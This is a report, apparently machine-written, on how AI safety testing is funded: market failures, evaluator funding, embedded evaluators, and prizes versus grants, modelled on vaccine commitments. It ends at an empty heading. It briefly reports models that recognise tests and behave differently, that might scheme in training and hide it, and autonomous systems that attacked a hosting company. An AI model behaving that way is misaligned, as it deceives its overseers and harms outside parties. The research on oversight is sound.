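# Paying for AI Safety Testing That No Market Rewards: Prizes, Vouchers, Advance Commitments and Public Procurement

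## Why does no market pay for testing against some AI risks?

Companies that build AI models test them before release, and some let outsiders test them too. Much of this testing has a commercial reason, because a bank, for example, will not buy a chatbot that invents account balances. Some of it has little commercial reason, because few customers pay extra to learn whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, although the answer may matter a great deal to everyone else. Economists call this a market failure, meaning that private buyers acting sensibly in their own interest buy less of something than society as a whole would want. Governments and charities have tried to correct similar failures elsewhere, above all in medicine, with prizes, promises to buy products that do not exist yet, tradable vouchers and public purchasing contracts. Whether those tools could pay for AI safety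 testing depends first on why the market does not.

### What adversarial testing involves

Adversarial testing means trying to make an AI system fail or do harm, to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Many researchers call it red-teaming. Testers adapt their approach to the system, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. They may be specialists searching for one kind of danger or generalists looking for any kind. They may work for the developer, for a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or for a third-party evaluator, which is an organisation separate from the company that built the model.

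What outside testers can find depends heavily on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access opens some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens all of them and lets the tester train the model further to see what abilities emerge. Outsiders often get black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to test. The UK institute and the safety lab Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wider access requires the developer's staff to supervise it, and a leak could expose trade secrets or show criminals a way around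 a safeguard.

The simplest kind of test result is a flaw that the developer can fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart that found safety problems, which developers fixed before launch. A result can also be a measurement, such as how often attacks get past a safeguard, or how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help (researchers call this "uplift"). Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety unless the search was thorough, and thorough searches cost money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers with little time or access miss things, that what a team finds depends on who is in it, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

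### A laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site tested whether AI help makes beginners more capable in a biology laboratory. The worry was that a chatbot might coach an untrained person through work that used to need an expert.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on harmless practice tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

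Four members of the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. AI may have helped modestly on single steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The range is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the lower rates it saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

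In tests on a computer, by contrast, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (Zhang, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Hands-on work was evidently harder for AI to help with, at least for 2025 models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the lab trial participants' conversations with those models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

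METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator that took part in the study, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. The money came as grants from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models). That $1.9 million is small next to the cost of developing a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants.

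### Where private demand falls short

If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the model's developer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Health ministries, hospitals and the public would want to know the result of such a trial, but they are not parties to the sale of a chatbot subscription, so its price does not reflect what the knowledge is worth to them.

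The courts could in principle push the cost of such harm back on to the company, which would then have a reason to test. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damages it might owe, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this among the distortions that can weaken a firm's incentive to take care. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

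In an invented example, an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, and a testing programme would halve that chance. On average, the programme saves society $500 million (0.0005 × $1 trillion). A company with assets of $100 billion saves at most $50 million (0.0005 × $100 billion), because others would bear the rest of the loss. If the programme costs $200 million, it is worth buying for society but not for the company. This problem would not arise with an accident that did $10 million of damage, because the company could pay in full. The $50 million figure also assumes that victims would win in court. Bengio and colleagues doubt that victims could count on winning, because AI harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and several firms may share the responsibility. Better liability rules or compulsory insurance might narrow the gap between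 what the company saves and what society saves.

Rivals also benefit from testing. The novice trial covered models from three companies, and its results are public, so a fourth company that contributed nothing can read them for free. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this problem in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Let V be the value of a good test to society and C the cost of producing it. For society, spending should continue until the last dollar adds one dollar of value. A private producer captures only a fraction of that value, α, so it maximises αV − C and stops sooner. If α is one tenth, it stops when another dollar would still bring society ten dollars of benefit.

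The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below one, so the model illustrates the problem more than it proves it. The model is about benchmarks, but Esposito and Zhang count adversarial testing among the investments that keep a benchmark valid. They also observe that tests become less useful over time, which may matter more in practice. As AI models improve and old questions leak into training data, a test distinguishes between them less and less, and writing a harder one requires scarcer experts. The laboratory trial became dated even faster, as four new frontier models came out while it was running.

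Companies can address free-riding by sharing the cost of testing, as some did through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing the cost does not help when the buyer would rather not know the result.

A developer that gets a bad test result has to act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. METR estimates that such safeguards probably take teams of engineers months to build. They also sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists, who are paying customers. A clean result helps sell the product, so a developer has some reason to prefer tests that are likely to produce one. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, arguing that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as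 many failures as possible.

That description does not fit every company. Developers often submit to outside tests that no law requires, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others helped design and run the novice trial. Still, a company that volunteers for a test can also shorten it, restrict it or skip it next time.

A developer that delays a release for testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. METR estimates that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared six months after that. Trials that fit the commercial schedule are much smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-release trial in which a few participants made plans on paper and did no laboratory work. The results were not statistically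 significant. Reflection acknowledges these limits and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for commercial leadership, each bearing only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a very high assumed risk of catastrophe and are not forecasts. The paper's reasoning about audits is more useful. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk,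 but each company still gains as much as before from hurrying.

METR thinks large trials are scarce mainly because too few people can run them, and sees cost as the lesser problem. If so, a large sum of money may not be enough. But the two explanations are compatible, because good teams tend to form where there is steady work, and so far nobody has regularly paid for this kind of trial.

### The testing that customers do pay for

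Companies do have a commercial reason to test for ordinary faults. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice about cancellations, the agency loses business and starts looking for a better model. A firm that leaks its customers' data also suffers directly, so it has reason to pay for security checks. Esposito and Zhang collect statements from the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia, IBM and other companies, and conclude that the industry now sees evaluation, more than capability, as the obstacle to safe and productive use. Trout similarly distinguishes product accidents, which market pressure helps to discourage, from catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction, where that pressure is weak.

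*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) gives the most explicit answer to how much safety investment customer demand produces. In its setup, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then decide how much to spend on safety training of their own, and finally compete for customers. Using the AI model makes production cheaper but leads to accidents, which cost the firm money through lost reputation or fines. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the size of the penalty for having too little, β is how quickly more data reduces that penalty, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

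Competition generally leads downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each firm wants lower costs than its rivals and part of what it gains comes at their expense. The provider makes every firm's product safer when it spends on safety, but bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. More competition does not always increase safety, since it also reduces the profits that pay for the investment.

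Tsoy states that the analysis covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. That omission is reasonable for a model in which accidents rise in step with use and show up in a firm's running costs. It is a large omission for this report, because a catastrophe that has never happened, and that would mostly hurt strangers, does not show up in those costs. Even for everyday errors, the company that builds the underlying AI model is the one likely to underinvest, and it also controls the access that testers need.

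### The parallel with medicines

Drug companies face a similar problem. A disease can kill many thousands of people a year and still attract little research if nearly all of them are poor, because they cannot pay enough to cover the cost of developing a treatment. New antibiotics sell badly, however much hospitals value having them, because doctors save them for infections that resist older drugs so that bacteria have less chance to develop resistance to the new ones.

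AI safety testing resembles both in that it mostly protects people other than those who order it, and much of its value lies in preventing harm. The comparison is imperfect because a clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, whereas it is difficult to check a tester's report of having looked hard and found nothing.

Push funding is money paid up front for effort, such as a grant or a salaried public laboratory. Pull funding is money promised in advance and paid only for a result. The novice trial had push funding, so its backers carried the risk that too few participants would finish for the result to be clear. With pull funding, the team would have had to find the $1.9 million itself and would have been paid only after delivering a trial that met the agreed standard.

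## Who pays for such testing today, and how much?

Developers do most of the testing themselves. When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a "system card", a document that describes the model and its tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplies much of the funding. The count relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, and it gives a clearer picture of who runs the tests than of what the tests cost.

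### Developers and the outsiders they pay

Some tests require computing infrastructure that few organisations outside the major AI developers have. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that, because few outside organisations had the infrastructure for this, the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

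For other tests, OpenAI brings in outside organisations to run their own evaluations, or asks specialists to try the model on problems from their field. It offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline payment. OpenAI says no payment depends on what an assessor finds.

In autumn 2026 the two best-known developers expanded this outside work. Over the summer, autonomous systems built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details alarmed many people in the field. In September Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar.

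Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which includes adversarial testing, checks on the models' safeguards, and assessments of whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture was already a customer of Anthropic, and the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code, before agreeing to evaluate it.

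The second arrangement involves no such payment. In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that took part in the novice trial. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

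OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

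The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots are also short. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, which makes it hard for an evaluator to hire permanent staff.

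### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns away donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers, according to METR's *Why donate?*. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, runs it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from the companies and their executives but accepts credits for using six companies' models, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Unlike METR, it takes donations from the companies' non-executive employees, as Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI*. In the summer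 of 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models without pay, using a secure computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which suggests that free computing covers only part of what an evaluator needs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar split. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

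FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, relies on philanthropic funding to stay independent and to work on problems that for-profit developers neglect, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. By contrast, Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

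An evaluator that refuses developers' fees still has to pay salaries, and most of the alternatives to those fees are gifts. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the funding for independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable".

### Philanthropy, the industry fund and governments

The largest gift came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR's other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

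Grants to other groups have been smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo, made before it became a company. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million. The full $13 million would support 14 staff for two years, or roughly $460,000 per person per year including all running costs. Kahn notes that few people have the right mix of skills and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Little of AVERI's money pays for tests, because its main work is developing standards and policy for auditing.

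AI developers and philanthropists jointly pay for the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, with the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It started with a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then.

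The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first beginning in April 2024. The second call for proposals closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, and the Forum announced the new grantees that December. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped research projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security, and mentions no plan to refill the fund. About five trials like the one with novices, at $1.9 million each, would have used up the original $10 million.

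Governments fund testing mainly by paying their own staff. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with OpenAI. Singapore's institute used a private set of questions to test the same Gemini model that AVERI tested.

Some public money also reaches outside evaluators. The UK institute donates to METR, and the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes that contract as a small part of its income. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access, which lowers the cost of a test, but somebody else must still pay the people who run it.

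### How the sums compare with the cost of AI development

The Audacious gift, the AI Safety Fund, the grant to Apollo and the money AVERI had raised by January 2026 total about $58 million. That figure excludes the government institutes' budgets, METR's other donations and everything developers spend in-house, so it is a minimum for outside funding, not an estimate of all spending on testing. If one leading model cost $500 million to develop, which is consistent with the estimate by Bengio and colleagues, these four sums, given over more than two years, would equal about 12% of that model's development cost.

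Anthropic's expected $1 billion averages $200 million a year, and at that rate the company would spend $58 million in less than four months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's is an expectation for building capacity, which is broader than buying tests, and much of the $58 million also pays for research and standards. Even so, if the plan holds, developers' own money will soon far exceed the recorded gifts, and evaluators that refuse it will be competing for staff with evaluators that accept it.

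Investors already value related skills far more than donors do. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Unlike a study of novices in a laboratory, Goodfire's tools have a commercial use, because they help developers understand and debug their own models.

### Which risks get tested

The money goes mainly to testing for a few dangers. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to act on its own over long periods, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, and of whether it would deceive people or evade oversight. The AI Safety Fund's 2025 call covered many of the same topics. The embedded assessments at OpenAI focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether safeguards would catch them if they did not.

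Biological risk gets regular attention, but mostly through cheap, quick methods such as benchmarks, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and expert panels. For two of its 2025 releases, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model that refuses no requests, and to judge how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. A panel can report within a release schedule, but it gives only the experts' opinion of what novices could do. In the laboratory trial, researchers observed novices attempting the work.

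Behaviour that appears during training and disappears before release has also had little outside scrutiny. Apollo argued in July 2026 that a model might begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so that tests of the finished product would find nothing. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo thinks developers are unlikely to buy such scrutiny because their own engineers are best placed to investigate the failures they already care about, and they have least reason to examine the failures that most need an outsider. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, because the scope it agreed with OpenAI excluded that question. The pilots with Apollo and METR now cover part of that gap, at one company and for a few months.

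Customers' needs shape the rest of the market. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). If tests miss a fault that customers would pay to avoid, they are even more likely to miss faults that mainly harm other people.

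Almost all of this money is either push funding, in which donors and governments pay for staff and projects up front, or private contracts, in which developers hire evaluators on negotiated terms. From 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits. This will make some of these contracts compulsory, but developers will still pay for them.

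OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the findings is a sensible protection, because an evaluator paid for favourable results would tend to find them. Pull funding could keep the same rule by paying for any clear answer, whether good or bad. None of the programmes described here promises in advance to pay a sum to any team that delivers such an answer.

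## When should a funder pay for results instead of effort?

A promise to pay any team that delivers a clear answer moves the risk of failure from the funder to the team. Whether this works well depends largely on what the funder and the team each know. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts on this basis, and *Innovation inducement prizes* (Williams) summarises the findings. If the government and the researchers both know what a project would cost and what it would be worth, a prize or contract beats a patent, provided the taxes that fund it do less economic damage than monopoly prices would. If the researchers know more, and the government has to set its terms before it can learn what they know, a patent may do better, because firms will use their own knowledge to drop projects of little value.

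Nobody can patent a finding that a model is dangerous and charge the people the model might have harmed. A funder of safety testing therefore has to decide for itself how much a test result is worth, and then choose between a grant, a contract and a reward.

### What the funder cannot see

A funder that gives grants has to choose projects before the work starts. Applicants know more about their own prospects than the funder does, and they have good reason to exaggerate them. *New Vaccine Markets I* (Kremer, 2001) suggests that this may be the best argument for pull funding, which pays only for results, because firms that must spend their own money go ahead only if they believe the project will work. Researchers may also put in less effort once they have a grant. They may turn to questions that interest them more, or to the next application, and neglect expensive, dull work such as field trials.

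Kremer illustrates the risk of paying for effort with the US Agency for International Development's attempt to develop a malaria vaccine, which had cost over $60 million by 1986. The first team's vaccine protected two of nine volunteers, yet the agency announced in 1984 that a vaccine should be ready for use around the world within five years. Expert reviewers advised against giving the second team more money, but the official in charge told the procurement office that the reviewers had endorsed the team's methods. The lead researcher then moved grant money into a personal account. Kremer calls the case extreme and says that many push programmes, which pay for effort, succeed. A case with this much fraud is weak evidence about ordinary grants, but it shows how little a funder may know about the work it pays for.

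Reimbursing a team's costs under a contract does not solve the problem. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) points out that the accounts show what a team spent, not what the work needed to cost, and that laboratories spread staff and equipment across many projects, which makes it hard to assign costs to any one of them.

Push funding has some advantages over rewards. Scientists on grants have career reasons to publish quickly, while a team competing for a reward has reason to keep its findings secret. Grants can also support work whose outcome nobody can describe in advance. Kremer gives the example of the Post-it Note, since no one could have offered a reward for it before it existed.

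### How large the reward must be

Kremer's rule is that a firm takes on a project if its chance of success, multiplied by the profit from success, exceeds the cost. The funder might not pay, so a second probability belongs in the rule. A team enters if

p × q × P ≥ c

where p is its chance of success, q the chance that the funder pays, P the reward and c the cost of trying. If an attempt costs $2 million and has a 25% chance of success, the reward must be at least $8 million when payment is certain. If the team thinks there is only an 80% chance of being paid, the reward must be $10 million. Maurer and Scotchmer apply the same logic to medicines: if one development effort in five succeeds, each success has to earn at least five times the average cost of an effort.

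A funder could instead give four teams $2 million each, for a total of $8 million. If each team has an independent 25% chance of success, at least one succeeds 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). An $8 million reward attracts only one team, because a second would reduce the first one's chance of winning. Four teams competing for one reward would each win about 17% of the time, so the funder would have to offer roughly $11.7 million to attract them all.

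| Arrangement | Teams | Chance of at least one success | Average cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grants of $2 million | 4 | 68% | $8 million |
| $8 million reward, payment certain | 1 | 25% | $2 million |
| $10 million reward, 80% chance of payment | 1 | 25% | $2 million |
| $11.7 million reward, payment certain | 4 | 68% | $8 million |

Rewards and grants cost the same on average if the number of teams is the same. Kremer reaches this conclusion too, for the ideal case in which the funder backs only worthwhile projects and researchers put their full effort into them.

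Pull funding has an advantage over grants when the funder is bad at picking applicants. If half of all applicants have no chance of success and only they know it, four grants awarded at random from a large pool would produce at least one success about 41% of the time. With the $11.7 million reward, the teams with no chance stay out and the figure remains 68%. This assumes that teams judge their own chances well. Kremer accepts that scientists in companies are over-optimistic too, but argues that executives and investors allow for it.

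One weakness of rewards is that teams may duplicate each other's work. If all four teams try the same approach, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 68% towards 25%. A single grant-maker could assign them different approaches, but a mistake in doing so could hold up the whole field. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests smaller payments along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that teams share them. Some repetition is useful in testing, because the first team's failure to find a problem is more believable if a second independent team also finds nothing.

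The entry condition also assumes that a team values a one-in-four chance of $8 million the same as a certain $2 million. That can be nearly true of a large drug company with dozens of projects, but not of a small non-profit. If AVERI, for example, spent $2 million on an attempt that failed, it would lose more than a quarter of the $7.5 million it had raised by January 2026, so it would want much more than $8 million to take the risk.

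Many teams could not enter because they do not have the $2 million. Kremer expected venture capital and large drug companies to finance small firms with good ideas, but a charity has no shares to sell. If backers wanted $3 million back on average for the $2 million they put in, the reward would have to rise to $12 million. Delay also raises the reward needed, but Delaney argues that a donor whose investments are growing fast gains by paying later, perhaps more than doubling what the money can buy. A reader of the essay objects that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the team does, since otherwise the team will want correspondingly more for waiting.

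Paying part of the cost up front eases both problems. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) conclude in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* that funders should share more of the risk when research is riskier, by covering costs in advance or committing to pay. In the example, a $1 million grant would cut the reward needed from $8 million to $4 million. The advance has to be less than the cost of the work it pays for. Kremer warns that if the payment for an early milestone exceeds the cost of reaching it, firms may collect the money even when they know they can go no further.

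### Hold-up and broken promises

A vaccine company pays for its research and its factory before it agrees a price with governments. Once it has spent that money, it is better off accepting any price above the cost of making each dose than selling nothing. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, call this the hold-up problem. Companies foresee it, so they build too little capacity or never develop the vaccine.

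Test results are even more exposed to hold-up, because handing over a finished report costs almost nothing. If a team ran a $2 million trial without a contract, a health ministry might offer only $100,000 for the findings. The developer also has leverage over the team, because it can restrict access to the model after the team has designed its test. That lowers p, and no promise by an outside funder can fully make up for it.

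A promise made in advance solves the first problem only if teams believe it, and the funder will be tempted to break its word once the result exists. *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (Kremer 2001) reports that courts have treated publicly advertised contests as binding contracts and almost always accept an independent judge's decision made in good faith. Kremer concludes that credibility depends more on who decides whether an entry qualifies, and by what rules, than on putting the money in a separate account. The proposed safeguards include long terms for the judges, some judges with industry experience, and a guaranteed minimum price. A programme that covers several diseases also has more reason to protect its reputation, because it will need other companies to trust it later.

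Firm rules have a drawback when circumstances change. Kremer (2004), in *on how to improve world health*, proposes releasing the sponsor from its commitment if a disease changes so radically that nobody needs the product any more. In AI, where four new frontier models came out during the novice trial, a clause like that could apply every few months. If a funder could cancel whenever a new model appeared, q would be low, but if it could never cancel, it might have to buy an answer about a model that few people still used.

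### Four conditions, applied to adversarial testing

Pull funding, which pays for results, works best when the funder can write down the goal, when checking a result costs less than producing it, when many teams might succeed, and when those teams trust the funder to pay. Without a written goal, a team cannot estimate p, its chance of success. If results are expensive to check, the funder spends its savings on judges and the teams expect disputes. If only one or two teams are capable, the funder might as well hire them, as Delaney also observes. Trust matters because a team's expected reward depends on q, the chance that the funder pays.

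#### Writing down the goal

Defining the required result in advance is hard even for vaccines. Kremer describes a hypothetical rule requiring 90% protection against every strain of malaria. Companies might then abandon a vaccine that gave 99% protection against most strains and 85% against the rest. A target for adversarial testing can be just as precise, such as getting past a named safeguard under stated rules. A funder could also specify the tasks, number of participants and measure of success for a trial like the one with novices.

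Writing a target is much harder for dangers that nobody has thought of. Maurer and Scotchmer describe "blue-sky" prizes, in which judges reward good work that no one had asked for, but a team cannot easily estimate its chance of winning one. *Incentivizing Innovation* (Kremer and Williams, 2010) proposes a market test for products meant for wide use, so that part of the reward depends on whether people want them. A market test is mostly unavailable for AI safety testing because the people whom the testing protects do not buy it, so experts would have to judge its value.

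#### Checking the result

A developer can often confirm a reported flaw by repeating the steps that produced it, which takes far less work than finding it. A human trial is harder to check. Auditors can inspect the data and protocol for much less than the cost of the trial, but they cannot be certain of the result without running the trial again. Convincingly checking a report that a model has no dangerous abilities may cost nearly as much as the original search.

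#### Finding enough teams

Many people can look for ways around a chatbot's safeguards, but far fewer can run a laboratory trial, and METR already sees the shortage of such people as a bigger obstacle than money. Developers also control access, which further limits who can take part. Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas, which probably rules out open competitions on some of the gravest risks, including biological weapons.

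A funder can pay separately for inventing a good test and for running it on each new model. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study a buyer that cannot verify research effort and does not know what implementing the resulting idea will cost. Their best scheme uses both a cash prize and the contract for the follow-on work. The inventor is favored for that contract if the idea is valuable enough and handicapped otherwise. For an evaluator that needs steady income to keep its staff, a few years of repeat testing could be worth more than the prize.

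#### Trusting the payer

A government, a large foundation or a developer could sign a binding commitment to pay for results. A developer would be promising to pay for unfavorable findings about its own product, so it would have a motive to dispute whether they met the terms. Having an independent judge decide would remove much of this concern.

### A test that finds nothing

An adversarial test may find nothing because the model is safe or because the test was weak, and the report can look much the same in either case.

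Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the ability is there, a thorough test would find it 90% of the time and a weak test 30% of the time. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, but if the weak test finds nothing, it is still about 15%.

If the funder pays only for discoveries, the thorough tester gets paid 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). The reward would have to be about $11 million to cover a testing cost of $2 million. For a danger with a 2% chance of being present, it would have to be about $111 million. Unless rewards rise that steeply, testers will look for common faults that are easy to find and neglect the rare, severe ones that the public most needs to know about.

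Paying only for clean results is worse, because the thorough tester would be paid 82% of the time and the weak one 94%, and the weak test is cheaper to run.

Paying the same for either answer removes both of these biases, but a tester can still give an answer after little work. The funder therefore has to specify how thorough the search must be. It could set requirements for the testers' expertise, level of access and minimum hours, or plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and see whether they find it. Many of these requirements describe effort, so the arrangement starts to resemble a well-supervised contract.

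The novice trial shows why it can be hard to choose a standard for payment. Far fewer participants finished the core tasks than the researchers had planned for, which left the result unclear. If payment had depended on the trial's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect), the team could have lost its $1.9 million because beginners found laboratory work harder than expected. If payment had instead depended on recruiting the agreed number of people and following the protocol, the funder would have paid in full for an unclear result. A compromise would be to cover most of the cost once the team completes the protocol, and add a bonus for a precise result in either direction.

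## Did the advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine work?

Donors have tried pull funding on a large scale with vaccines. In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries a year.

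Donors funded an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set specification, or to top up its price. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, ran the pilot. The pilot greatly increased the supply of pneumococcal vaccine and probably got it to poor countries sooner. There is little sign that it sped up the invention of new vaccines, and the donors probably paid at least one company more than it needed.

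### How the contracts worked

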